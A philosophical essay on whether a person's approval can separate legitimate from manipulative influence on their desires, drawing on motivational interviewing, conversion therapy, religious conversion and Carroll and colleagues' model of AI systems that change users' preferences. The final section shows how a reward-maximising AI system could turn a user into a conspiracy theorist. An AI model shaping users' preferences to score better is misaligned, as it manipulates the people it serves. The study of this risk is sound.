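Some therapists steer the conversation deliberately. William Miller introduced motivational interviewing in 1983 as a way to talk to problem drinkers. Most of them are ambivalent about drinking, so when a counsellor tells them to stop, they often argue for continuing. A counsellor using Miller's method tries to get the client to make the case for change. She might ask what worries him about his drinking, repeat his answer in slightly stronger words, and gather such remarks into a summary. If he says that he enjoys the pub but hates how his daughter looks at him, she will probably respond to the part about his daughter. Practitioners call statements in favour of change "change talk" and statements against it "sustain talk".

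Theresa Moyers and Tim Martin checked whether this has the intended effect on clients' speech in *Therapist Influence on Client Language During Motivational Interviewing Sessions* (2006). They used recordings from Project MATCH, a large American trial of treatments for alcohol problems. They classified each remark by therapist and client and calculated which kinds tended to follow which. Change talk was more likely after the therapist did what the method recommends, and resistance was more likely after the therapist confronted or warned the client. But therapists may behave better with clients who already want to change. Glynn and Moyers therefore had interviewers switch back and forth between two styles within one conversation with each student, in *Chasing Change Talk* (2010). The students produced more change talk while the interviewer was trying to evoke it.

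It is less clear that change talk makes people drink less. When Molly Magill and colleagues combined the available studies in 2014, they found that sustain talk predicted worse outcomes, but change talk alone did not reliably predict better ones. Still, the method is clearly intended to work through change talk. One influence on it was Daryl Bem's theory that people work out what they believe partly by listening to what they say. The ethical worry is also clear, because a client may leave convinced that he talked himself into sobriety, without noticing how the therapist chose which of his sentences to repeat.

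Miller answered this worry in *On the Ethics of Motivational Intervention* (1994), and he and Stephen Rollnick returned to it in later editions of their textbook. Their main defence is that the motives belong to the client. The therapist draws out a conflict between the client's drinking and things he already cares about, and the method cannot work without such a conflict. The client also does most of the talking and remains free to disagree. Miller and Rollnick add that a counsellor should not steer when she stands to gain from a particular choice, and that she should explore both sides evenly when the right choice depends on the client's own values, as with donating a kidney. In 2013 they added compassion to the basic elements of the method, partly because a salesman could use the other elements for his own profit.

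The first part of this defence is only partly convincing, because an ambivalent person has motives of his own on both sides. A skilled interviewer working for a casino could ask a reluctant gambler what he misses about the tables, repeat the most wistful part of his answer and send him back with reasons that are entirely his own. The restrictions distinguish the counsellor from this interviewer more clearly. She is working for the client's good and would not mind if he knew how she chose her questions, while the casino's interviewer depends on the gambler not thinking about it. Miller and Rollnick thus defend steering by appealing to the interviewer's purpose and the client's welfare. They don't need to claim that the client ends up near where he began, and the treatment would have largely failed if he did.

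### Wanting not to want a drink

The drinker's conflict suggests that it would be better to ask what he thinks of his own desires than whether he agreed to each session. Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose this for software in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*. They object that the methods of Carroll and colleagues and of Farquhar and colleagues ignore whether users welcome changes in their tastes. They argue that a system must learn people's meta-preferences to tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

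They distinguish four combinations. Someone may like a thing and be glad he likes it, which they call a righteous pleasure, or like it and wish he didn't, which is a guilty pleasure. He may also dislike a thing and be either glad or sorry that he does. Their example is someone who dislikes exercise and is unhappy about that.

A simple test based on their proposal would work as follows. Let $p$ be the person's present preference, $p'$ the preference after the influence, and $\succ_m$ the ranking that expresses the person's meta-preferences. The influence passes if

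$$p'\succ_m p.$$

A man craves whisky every evening but would rather be indifferent to it. Therapy that reduces the craving passes the test, however different he becomes from the drinker he would have remained. If a bar sends him vouchers until he craves whisky at lunchtime as well, the bar fails. The test corrects the natural-shift baseline in both cases. It also accounts for meta-preferences, which the reward functions in the 2024 paper could not do directly.

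Ashton and Franklin see that this needs refining. Someone can have a guilty pleasure without wanting to lose it, like a professor who is embarrassed by her love of soap operas but still looks forward to the next episode. They therefore separate feelings about a present desire from conative preferences, their term for wishes about which desires to have in future. They also discuss preference-change preferences, which concern how a desire is changed. If the drinker's wife secretly puts a drug in his coffee that makes alcohol nauseating, he may lose his taste for whisky as he wished and still be furious about how it happened.

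With that last refinement, an assessor has to compare the man before and after, and also find out what the wife did and what he would have thought of it. For software, Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users for consent before showing them something likely to change their tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about what they will see. This would rule out the wife's method, since she didn't ask. But the person's own approval still settles the matter, so the proposal works only if that approval deserves such authority.

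### When the meta-preference is the problem

The drinker's wish is healthier than the desire, but for a woman with anorexia the desire may be healthier. She despises herself for getting hungry and would rather not want food, which makes it a guilty pleasure in Ashton and Franklin's terms. An online group that teaches her to suppress her hunger therefore passes the test above, while a therapist who helps her enjoy meals again fails it.

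Shame can produce the same reversal in someone who isn't ill. A man whose father mocked him for crying may hate his wish for comfort and want to be rid of it. A therapist who thinks the wish is fine and the shame is the problem will try to change the meta-preference, not the wish. This is ordinary therapy, but Ashton and Franklin write that a system does badly if it denies people the future preferences they want to have. By that standard, the therapist should help him stop wanting comfort.

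One reason Ashton and Franklin give for trusting meta-preferences is that they tend to be more stable than preferences. Someone who smells chips may want them and still want to be a healthy eater. But harmful meta-preferences can be stable too, since anorexia can last for decades and shame learned at six can last a lifetime. Ashton and Franklin also allow preferences about meta-preferences, and further levels above those, so the man who hates his wish for comfort could ask whether he wants to be someone who hates it. He may well answer that he does, because men ought to, so the shame may extend to the higher levels as well.

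They also concede that a recommender could first influence a user's meta-preferences and then change his preferences with his apparent approval. They leave open how easily this could be done. Families and churches do it all the time, usually without trying to get round a test, which partly answers the question for people.

### Sexual-orientation change efforts

The hardest case for the proposal is the attempt to make gay, lesbian or bisexual people heterosexual. Researchers call this sexual-orientation change efforts, and critics and the press usually call it conversion therapy. In the 1960s some therapists gave men electric shocks while showing them pictures of other men. Talking therapies, support groups and prayer are more common now. Some clients are sent by their parents or pastors, but others are adults who ask for it, often because their religion forbids gay relationships. A man who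 asks for it is like the drinker, because he has a desire he wants to lose. If a therapist could reduce that desire, the therapist would pass the meta-preference test, as the drinker's therapist would.

Some clients are also satisfied afterwards. In 2003 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer published telephone interviews with 200 people who claimed that their sexual orientation had changed for at least five years, and most of them described substantial changes. The study attracted much attention because Spitzer had helped to remove homosexuality from the list of disorders thirty years earlier. But he had recruited people who already believed they had changed, largely through religious groups and therapists who promoted efforts to change orientation, and he relied entirely on their own reports. In 2012 he apologised to gay people and wrote that he had no way to tell whether the accounts were true.

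For a 2002 study, Ariel Shidlo and Michael Schroeder interviewed 202 former clients of therapy meant to change sexual orientation. Of these, 26 regarded the treatment as a success and 176 as a failure. The sample was skewed toward failures because the first advertisements asked for people whom such therapy had harmed. John Dehlin and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,612 current and former Mormons who had experienced same-sex attraction. At least 73% of the men and 43% of the women had tried to change, often for years. They overwhelmingly described the attempts as ineffective or damaging, although some reported less depression or said they had come to accept their attractions.

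A task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 83 studies, from 1960 to 2007, of therapy meant to change sexual orientation. Its 2009 report concluded that lasting change was uncommon. Most of the studies were too weak to establish how often the therapy caused harm, but some participants reported depression, suicidal thoughts or a loss of all sexual feeling. Others valued the company of people with the same conflict. The task force thought they could get this from therapy that didn't try to change their orientation.

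Later research has strengthened the case for harm without settling it. John Blosnich and colleagues (2020) studied a national sample of 1,518 American adults from sexual minorities, of whom 7% had been through change efforts. After adjusting for other bad childhood experiences, they found that this group had nearly twice the odds of having considered suicide. But the survey asked about change efforts and suicidal thoughts at the same time, and people who were already unhappy may have been more likely to seek such treatment or to have families who pushed them into it. Paul Sullins (2022) reanalysed the data and argued that much of the suicidal thinking came first, though dates recalled years later are unreliable evidence for either side. A randomised trial would answer the question, but few ethics committees would approve one.

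Professional bodies have not waited for it. The American Psychological Association opposes the practice, and the World Psychiatric Association declared in 2016 that it is wholly unethical to treat something that is not a disorder. They would judge an ordinary therapy with weak evidence much less firmly.

The drinker and the gay client are not a close match, because the drinker's therapist sometimes delivers the change and the gay client's usually doesn't. A closer pair is two devout gay men who both end up celibate, active in their churches and content with their lives. The first man's therapist told him that his attraction was a sickness caused by a distant father, and played on his disgust until he stopped seeing the friends who had accepted him. The second man's therapist told him that he wasn't ill and discussed partnership, celibacy and a change of church with equal patience, as the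 2009 task force recommended. He chose celibacy because his faith mattered more to him than a relationship. Both men had asked for help to live by their religion, and both approve of the result. If their contentment is equally firm and lasting, no version of the endorsement baseline that relies on their actual approval can distinguish between the two therapists.

### What consent contributes

Supporters of a right to therapy aimed at changing sexual orientation argue that refusing it is paternalistic. Mark Yarhouse and Warren Throckmorton made this case against bans in 2002, on the grounds that clients should be free to choose their goals and that therapists should respect religious convictions. Therapists help people become less ambitious or stay in unhappy marriages if that is what they want, so it seems inconsistent to override a client's goal only when it concerns sexuality.

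The psychologist Gerald Davison had reached the opposite view by the mid-1970s. He had earlier published a technique for redirecting sexual fantasies, but in *Homosexuality: The Ethical Challenge* (1976) he argued that therapists should stop offering to change people's orientation, even to clients who ask. He doubted that clients asked freely when gay people faced so much contempt, and he thought that the mere availability of a cure helped sustain that contempt. The second argument concerns people who never see a therapist, and a client cannot consent for them. The first is harder to apply consistently, because social pressure also brings people to therapy for their drinking, weight or temper.

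Consent still matters, because even good therapy is an imposition without it. A fifteen-year-old whose parents force him into treatment therefore has a complaint that an adult volunteer lacks. A threat can also deprive consent of most of its value, as when the mathematician Alan Turing accepted hormone injections in 1952 because the alternative was prison. Consent also requires honest information. A therapist who promises a gay client that he will become heterosexual is promising something that, on the evidence, will probably not happen. Many actual cases fail this requirement, so we can object to them without deciding whether the client's wish was a good one.

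But a well-informed client might still want to try conversion therapy, and someone might one day invent a method that works. Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu warned in *Brave New Love* (2014) that opponents who rely on the therapy's failure would then lose their main argument. Those opponents would have to explain why a man's wish to stop being attracted to men differs from a drinker's wish to stop craving whisky. The natural answer is that heavy drinking damages the liver and the family whatever anyone thinks of it, whereas most of the misery in being gay comes from other people's hostility.

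Even that answer does not cover every case. A Mormon might enjoy one glass of wine a week, with no noticeable harm, and want to stop enjoying it because his church forbids alcohol. His wish comes from the same kind of source as the gay client's, and the desire he wants to lose is just as harmless. But most people would see nothing wrong with a therapist helping him. He would be giving up much less than the gay client, who would lose his chance of falling in love with someone who could love him back.

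## Does endorsement settle whether a conversion was legitimate?

The Mormon who asks a therapist to end his liking for wine already accepts his church's teaching on alcohol. Many believers learned their religion from their parents, but others asked for instruction as adults, before they believed any of it. These converts look like the ideal case for the endorsement baseline. They are neither babies nor ill when they ask for help in changing, and those who stay usually approve of the result.

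### Two ways into a faith

The Catholic Church prepares unbaptised adults for baptism through the catechumenate, a procedure from the first centuries of Christianity that fell out of use and returned after the Second Vatican Council, with a new rite in 1972. It begins with a period of inquiry in which people meet parishioners and ask questions without committing themselves to anything. Those who want to go on become catechumens in a public ceremony. Under the American bishops' rules, they then normally spend at least a year studying doctrine and trying out parish life, with a sponsor to talk to. At the start of Lent the bishop accepts those who seem ready, and a priest baptises them at Easter.

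Catechumens can stop at any of these stages, and a priest may advise them to wait. Church law forbids anyone to force a person into the faith. A 1965 decree of the Council also forbids enticing people by improper means, and asks clergy to look into converts' motives. In practice, some people enrol because they are marrying a Catholic, and stopping is awkward for them even though they are allowed to. The Church regards baptism as permanent, although nobody can make the new member attend.

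David Molko's introduction to the Unification Church was different. By his account, recruiters approached him at a San Francisco bus stop in 1979, when he was a recent law graduate. They described a community of socially concerned people and denied that it was religious. He went to dinner, then to a rural camp, and only later learned that the group followed the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon. By then he liked the people, so he stayed and eventually joined. He sued after deprogrammers hired by his parents persuaded him to leave. In 1988 the California Supreme Court allowed him and another former member to take a fraud claim to trial. The judges stressed that the claim was about recruiters hiding who they were, and that no court could examine whether the church's teachings were true.

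Molko came to reject the group, but many people who join demanding groups never do. Suppose Clare and Nina are both lonely in a new city and become Catholics. Clare goes through the catechumenate in an ordinary parish. Nina meets friendly people at a free language class. After a month they take her to the country for a weekend, where they mention God for the first time, and she likes them so much that she asks them to teach her. They belong to a strict lay community with the same creed as Clare's parish. Its leaders tell her that doubts come from the devil, discourage her from phoning her sister and have her pay her salary into a common fund. Ten years later, Clare and Nina hold the same beliefs equally firmly, and each thinks joining was the best decision of her life. Each asked for instruction beforehand and approves afterwards, so a test that relies on their actual approval gives the same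 result for both conversions.

### The dispute about brainwashing

One could break the tie by denying that Nina's approval is really hers. The journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950 to describe what the Chinese Communists did to prisoners and citizens. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had gone through such programmes. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he described methods such as compulsory confession and control over everything people heard. Most of his Western subjects had been in prison, and few kept their new convictions for long after returning home.

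In the 1970s and 1980s the psychologist Margaret Singer and others argued that new religious movements did something similar to recruits without locking them up. Most sociologists of religion disagreed. Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church in Britain for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). Of roughly 1,000 people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979, about 90% did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. The American Psychological Association had asked Singer to lead a task force on the subject, but in 1987 one of its boards rejected the task force's report for lacking scientific rigour. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position. In 1990 a federal court refused to admit Singer's testimony about such influence because scientists in the field did not generally accept her theory.

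Barker's figures rule out a technique that overpowers nearly everyone who encounters it. They don't show that recruiters behaved well, because recruiters can be deceptive even if they fool only one person in ten. Researchers also continue to disagree about the minority who stay. Benjamin Zablocki argued in the late 1990s that brainwashing may explain why some members find it so hard to leave such groups, though it does not explain why people join. On his account, a group can make leaving so emotionally painful that members can no longer seriously consider it. Critics such as Dick Anthony replied that this revision keeps the main flaw of the old theory, the idea that members lose the power to choose.

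If the sociologists are right, we can't dismiss Nina's approval as the symptom of a broken mind. She asked for instruction because she wanted it, as far as she understood what it was. But the high turnover also makes members' approval weak evidence about how a group treats people. When most recruits soon leave, a survey of current members will reach the few whom the group suited and those who felt unable to leave.

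### Consent to an unfamiliar value

Prior endorsement requires Clare to approve of becoming a believer before she is one. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that choices of this kind pose a special problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that an experience is transformative in her sense if it teaches a person what something is like, which they could not have learned without it, and also changes their core preferences or aims. Paul's main example is having a first child, and other philosophers have argued that religious conversion is also transformative.

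In standard decision theory, a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. Clare can estimate how likely she is to come to believe. But she has never prayed with conviction, so on Paul's view she doesn't know what that is like and has no value of her own to give it. Any value she guessed would be based on preferences that the conversion may replace. So when she enrols, she approves of a change whose main attraction she cannot yet assess.

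Several philosophers think that Paul exaggerates the difficulty. Someone who has looked after a much younger brother knows something about parenthood, and Clare learns something about Catholic life by going to Mass for a year. Paul replies that a person who already knows enough will not find the experience transformative. Some suggest relying on other people's reports. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that many people have looked into. If they are all glad they looked, it seems rational to look too, even though nobody can describe what they saw.

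But a faith has often already changed the people who recommend it. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rely on what mothers tell her. She also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their own children exist. Clare's sponsor and Nina's new friends are also witnesses of this kind. They can all sincerely report that faith has made them happy.

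We could also set a lower standard for prior endorsement. A patient can consent to an operation without knowing how it will feel, as long as the surgeon explains the risks and stops if the patient refuses. By that standard, Clare's consent was good enough because she knew whom she was dealing with and could leave, while Nina's was poor. This seems right, but the verdict depends on what the recruiters told Nina and how easily she could leave. Endorsement doesn't distinguish the two cases, since both women approved of becoming believers without knowing what believing would be like.

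### Opting, converting and drifting

Some converts never give prior approval. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, uses "opting" for an irreversible decision that will transform a person's beliefs and desires. The opter knows this when deciding, and afterwards still judges how things went by comparison with the rejected life. A convert also knows that his life is about to change, but he feels that he has no choice, and he comes to see his earlier life as wrong or wicked.

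The prior endorsement test gives an odd result for St Paul. He had not considered Christianity and approved of it before the road to Damascus, so his conversion fails the test, although it is hard to identify anyone who manipulated him. Ullmann-Margalit contrasts converts like Paul with Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, who were born Jewish and became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers. Both chose deliberately and knew what they were getting, so their conversions easily pass the test, but they may have changed little except their official religion.

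For people who have to opt, Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking the decision into smaller, reversible steps, as when a couple lives together before marrying. The catechumenate does much the same for Clare. But small steps can also lead to what Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting, in which a person makes a series of minor decisions and sees only afterwards that together they set the course of her life. Nina agreed first to a language class, then to a weekend and finally to a shared house. The steps were small, but after each one she had less money and fewer outside friends to go back to. She consented more often than people do in most marriages, but someone who recorded only her consent would miss these losses.

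### Aspiring to believe

Agnes Callard (2017) offers the best defence of consent to values that a person cannot yet appreciate. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, she contrasts aspiration with self-cultivation. A self-cultivator acquires skills or habits that serve values she already has, like a lawyer who learns golf to meet clients. An aspirant acquires a new value through her own work, rather than having the change done to her.

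*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) sets out an apparent dilemma. If a person's new values are continuous with her old ones, she has not really changed, but if they are not, it is hard to see how her old self could be responsible for them. Callard's answer depends on "proleptic reasons", which are provisional reasons for pursuing something whose value one grasps only dimly. Her example in *Proleptic Reasons* is a person learning to appreciate classical music, who can't yet hear what is good about a symphony but knows that her appreciation is defective and wants to improve it. She may need a more ordinary incentive to get through the concert, such as a friend's company, but she would be disappointed if she always needed one.

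On this account, Clare's consent need not be blind. In October she finds Mass dull, suspects the fault is partly hers and keeps going to find out what the others see in it. By March she understands a little more and has slightly better reasons for continuing. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that she rejects the idea that a person decides once to be changed and the transformation then unfolds. Clare approves many times, and she knows more each time. Callard thinks even becoming a parent is less of a leap than Paul supposes, because people often spend years thinking about it and learning what it involves.

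*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard, objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but have no real desire to engage in them. Many inquirers do have that desire, since they come to a church because they love the singing. But Callard could accept mixed motives and still claim that people can act on a value they only partly grasp.

The greater difficulty is that Nina aspires too. She felt that her life lacked something, and when the community's long prayers bored her, she took the boredom as a fault to overcome. Aspirants discount their own reactions because they think they are not yet good judges. This is sensible with an honest teacher, but it makes them easy for a dishonest one to exploit, since they take every doubt as another sign of immaturity. Callard could answer that Nina's change was not her own work, because other people hid who they were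 and arranged what she would hear. This is plausible and explains what was wrong with Nina's conversion better than any record of her consent does, but it applies only once someone has found out what those people did.

### Why later gladness proves so little

If people can't fully judge a faith in advance, it might seem fairer to ask them afterwards whether they endorse their conversion. Clare now knows what praying with conviction is like, and she is glad she converted. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines when such gladness counts in favour of a choice. She starts with a harmless case. One evening she realised she would be glad the next day if she worked on her paper instead of going to the cinema, and concluded that she should work.

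1. Some gladness obviously doesn't count. A drug might make a person delighted with terrible choices, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that a worthless expedition had succeeded. Harman sets these cases aside and considers only later attitudes that are reasonable and well informed.
2. To get from later gladness to a present reason, we need a principle linking the two. She calls it Reflection for Desires. If I can reasonably expect that I will reasonably prefer something later, and that I will be no worse a judge then, I should prefer it now.
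3. The principle is attractive because a similar one seems to hold for beliefs. If I know that I will believe something tomorrow on better evidence, I should treat my future self as an expert and believe it today.
4. But a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby can predict that she will love the child and won't wish it away. That preference will be reasonable. It is still not reasonable for her to want a baby now, because her life will go much better if she waits. So the principle is false.
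5. The difference between beliefs and preferences explains why. A belief aims at the truth, which stays the same, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves and on who that person has become. Both can change between the choice and the later verdict.

Harman also uses the case of parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. They will come to love the deaf adult he becomes and will not wish he were different. She thinks they should still choose the implant, because deafness limits a life in ways that the goods of being deaf do not outweigh. Many disability advocates reject that claim, but the argument does not depend on it, since the teenager's case is enough to refute the principle.

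Harman denies that the girl's future love for her child makes it reasonable to conceive now. She is claiming more than that the girl would be glad either way, since that alone might leave both choices reasonable, as with two equally good holidays. Harman applies the same reasoning to someone who joins the army reserves, becomes tougher and more respectful of authority, and learns to admire those traits.

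Gladness still has some value as evidence. Harman was glad the day after she worked on her paper because working had been the better choice, so her gladness was a good guide to what she should have done. Gladness is not good evidence when it comes from attachment to someone, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Religious conversion tends to produce both. Clare loves her fellow parishioners, and she can hardly see the agnostic she might have been as herself. Neither can Nina. Even if neither woman is deluded, her approval does not vindicate the people who converted her, because they helped make her the person who now approves.

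### Happy either way

Legal scholars have met the same problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, by arguing that they make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, finds the phrase clear enough when people already know what they want, or need help with self-control. He finds it ambiguous when people would be content with the result of any of several nudges, or when the nudge shapes the preferences they judge by. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the standard gives no unique answer for transformative choices, since people may be happy with whatever they chose. They suggest that comparing welfare directly might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether the goods are comparable. Relying on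 that comparison would mean no longer treating the chooser's own judgment as final.

A note in *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of Ullmann-Margalit's essay, describes a man who put off having children because he did not want to become boring, as his friends had. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. His earlier self would have disapproved of both the new preferences and his having them, while his later self approved of both. The note ends with a question: on whose behalf could anyone say whether he had decided rightly?

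Using later endorsement as a test of manipulation is worse than having no guidance, because the more thoroughly a method produces approval, the more safely it passes. A parish priest who leaves a few converts with mixed feelings does worse on this test than a community whose converts have none. An AI objective that scores everything by a person's final preferences has the same flaw.

Measuring how strongly people approve doesn't help. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely hold her life together and knows that a fifth child would disrupt it. If she has the child, she will be passionately glad of it. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been prudent. The worse choice would produce the stronger approval. Hardship may also strengthen approval. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some women read embarrassing words aloud before they could join a discussion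 group that was deliberately dull. These women rated the group more highly than women who had joined on easier terms did.

Richard Pettigrew has proposed a compromise in which a person's earlier and later selves both get a say. Suppose, simplifying his proposal, that before converting Clare gives Catholic life a value of 2 and her present life a value of 6. If she converts, she will come to give Catholic life a value of 9. If she doesn't, her values will stay as they are. With a weight of $w$ on her earlier self and $1-w$ on her later one, converting scores

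$$2w+9(1-w)=9-7w,$$

while staying out scores 6. With equal weights converting gets 5.5 and loses, but if the earlier self's weight falls to 0.4 it gets 6.2 and wins. Someone has to choose the weights and assume that the two selves measure value on the same scale. Paul objects that Pettigrew also treats a person's future self like a stranger whose interests they must balance against their own. And since Nina's numbers could be exactly the same as Clare's, no choice of weights would separate them.

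### The grateful child

Parents often defend a strict upbringing by predicting that the child will thank them one day. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, argues that this defence of decisions that shape who another person becomes is tempting but has limits. It is especially tempting with small children, who do not yet have settled values for parents to consult, so the only actual approval available is their gratitude as adults.

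But that gratitude has the weaknesses Harman describes. The village daughter whose parents beat her for questioning their sect is now a contented adult member. She loves her parents, and when she imagines growing up in a secular family, she pictures someone else and is glad not to be that person. Her gratitude may be reasonable, as the deaf adult's contentment is. But it doesn't excuse the beatings, and the daughter of the honest couple in the same village could express the same gratitude.

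Some gratitude is more informative. If the woman is also glad that her parents taught her to swim, her gratitude doesn't depend on anything peculiar to her upbringing. She would probably have been glad of it as a Methodist or an atheist, because swimming is useful and pleasant in most lives. Since the benefit explains her gratitude, her gratitude is a good reason to think the lessons were worth having. It doesn't show that the teaching was legitimate, because she might have learned just as well from a father who threatened to let her drown.

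### People who leave

Regret does not show that an influence was manipulative, any more than approval shows that it was legitimate. Imagine that Clare loses her faith at fifty after reading widely and thinking about suffering. She now believes that she wasted twenty years, and she tells friends that the parish brainwashed her. But her sponsor had answered her questions honestly and she had been free to leave, so her loss of faith does not make the parish's instruction manipulative in retrospect.

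Leaving a religion can transform a person as much as joining it did. Ullmann-Margalit notes that people also convert away from religion, and she describes converts as condemning their former lives. The former believer's verdict on the Church may thus be as much a product of leaving as her earlier enthusiasm was of joining. Research on people who left new religious movements supports this caution. In the 1980s Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left such groups voluntarily. Only 9% felt they had been duped or brainwashed, while about two-thirds thought the experience had made them wiser. Trudy Solomon, who surveyed former Unification Church members, found that those who had been in contact with deprogrammers and anti-cult campaigners were more likely to explain their membership as brainwashing. This may partly reflect who sought such contact, or whose families arranged it, but it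 is also what we would expect if people learn from their new companions how to describe their past.

Former members' testimony is still useful because they know things that outsiders do not, such as whether recruiters gave a false name or how many hours people slept. Other witnesses and documents can often confirm such reports. An investigator can therefore believe Molko's account of the conversation at the bus stop without accepting his overall verdict on the church. The same applies to a current member's account of the kindness she met there.

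People can resent a good education in the same way. In *The Uses of Literacy* (1957), Richard Hoggart described the working-class "scholarship boy" whose schooling separates him from his family without making him feel at home anywhere else. Such a man may wish he had left school at fifteen and stayed close to his brothers, and he may be right that he would have been happier. He may use what his teachers taught him to argue that they should have left him alone. They may still have taught him fairly and encouraged him to think for himself.

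Harman leaves open whether regret can mislead in exactly the way that gladness does. Love can make it reasonable to prefer the worse outcome, and she asks whether some aversion could make it reasonable to wish an action undone even though it was right and better in every way that mattered. She finds no clear example. Even if regret never misleads in this way, a defender of later endorsement would still have to show that regretting a change is good evidence of how someone brought it about, and the scholarship boy regrets what he lost through his schooling, not how his teachers behaved.

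### Whose reflection?

Idealised endorsement is what the person would approve of if calm and fully informed, and using it as the test corrects some of the errors above. A convert who approves only because her teachers forged a miracle would stop approving if she found out, and a tired or frightened recruit might decide differently after a month at home.

But the answer may depend on which Clare does the reflecting. Clare as she was before she converted, given all the facts, might conclude that a life of prayer was interesting but not for her, while Clare as she is now might conclude that it was the only life worth having. Ullmann-Margalit explains how they could disagree without either of them reasoning badly. A transformative choice can change how people organise their experience, including what they notice and treat as evidence, even if their general principles of rationality stay the same.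 When a sick friend recovers, the earlier Clare would credit good medicine, while the present Clare would also see an answered prayer.

Requiring more information doesn't obviously remove the difference. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that some lives can't be compared from the inside, because living them depends on not knowing others. Nobody who vividly remembers ten years as a nightclub singer can share the experience of a nun who entered the convent at eighteen and never doubted. Connie Rosati worried in 1995 that absorbing so much information might change someone's personality, and that it would then be unclear why the changed person's advice should bind the original.

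Standards of good reflection also differ between traditions. A secular philosopher may want Clare to step back from her loyalties and examine each belief as an outsider would. Her priest may think that nobody understands the faith from that distance, and that she should pray about it and consult the saints. Nina's leaders would tell her to distrust any thought that leads away from the community. The leaders' standard is bad, but to explain why, we have to defend a view about openness to criticism. We can't base that view on what Nina would approve of, because her approval depends on which standard she reflects by.

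This would matter less if people who were formed differently eventually agreed. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), held that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in the same circumstances. Nobody can observe fully rational people, but the views of actual experts on religion give his claim little support. In a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 15% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 72% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. Believers are probably more likely to choose that specialism, but both groups are trained and well informed, have read many of the same arguments, and still disagree. A defender of convergence can say that none of them is ideally rational, which is true but leaves the claim untestable.

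People from different traditions may agree more about methods than about creeds. A Jesuit, a rabbi and an atheist could all accept that recruiters should say who they are and that inquirers should be free to leave. An idealised test that relied on this agreement would distinguish Clare's case from Nina's, but it would do so by judging how their teachers behaved.

Nina could even satisfy a demanding version of the test. Suppose she learns everything about the language class, including the notes in which her friends discussed how lonely she was. She spends six months with her sister, sleeps well, reads the community's critics and talks to people who left. She still believes at the end, and she is glad her friends deceived her, because she would never have knowingly gone to a class run by Catholics and would have missed what she now considers the truth. Given what she has come to love, her gladness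 may be reasonable. A defender of idealised endorsement could insist that a truly ideal Nina would condemn the lie, but he would have to decide that the lie was wrong before he could know what an ideal Nina would think of it.

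## Can a better baseline separate good influence from bad?

A defender of baselines could accept every counterexample so far and still hope for a better baseline, perhaps one that combines several of the old ones. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a general reason to doubt that this will work. They tell two stories about an AI system that changes what someone wants, and most readers will react to them differently even though the same mathematical model describes both.

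### Bob and Diana

In the first story, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and stays one until it stops, when he returns to his old self. The original Bob never wants to see such material, even if he becomes a believer, while the changed Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops believing.

In the second story, Diana is lying on the couch, tired and scrolling through gloomy news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, though she knows she won't welcome it then.

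Carroll and colleagues use "selves" to mean the same person with different preferences. Bob's two selves give the system's actions the same scores as Diana's two selves do.

| | System does nothing | System influences |
|---|---|---|
| Original self (Bob before, Diana tired) | 10 | −100 |
| Changed self (Bob after, Diana energised) | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system acts three times, and the person scores each action at the time. If the system influences Bob every time, the original Bob scores the first action and the changed Bob scores the other two, for a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If it does nothing, the original Bob scores all three, for a total of 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. A system that maximises this total will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and, by the same arithmetic, get Diana off the couch. Over two steps, the totals would be 0 and 20, so the system would leave both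 of them alone.

Scoring everything by the person's initial self protects Bob, because three rounds of conspiracy theories now score −300, while doing nothing scores 30. But it also rules out the trainer's nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table below applies each to three steps of the model.

| How the objective scores the system's actions | Always influence | Do nothing | Best policy for both Bob and Diana |
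|---|---|---|---|
| By the self of each moment | 100 | 30 | influence |
| By the final self | 300 | 30 | influence |
| By the initial self | −300 | 30 | do nothing |
| By the self that would exist without the system | −300 | 30 | do nothing |
| By the self of each moment, if the natural course stays unchanged | not allowed | 30 | do nothing |
| By the self of the moment, looking one step ahead | −100 | 10 | do nothing |
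| By a self the designers prefer: the original | −300 | 30 | do nothing |
| By a self the designers prefer: the changed one | 300 | −300 | influence |
| Only policies that no possible self likes less than inaction | not allowed | allowed | do nothing |

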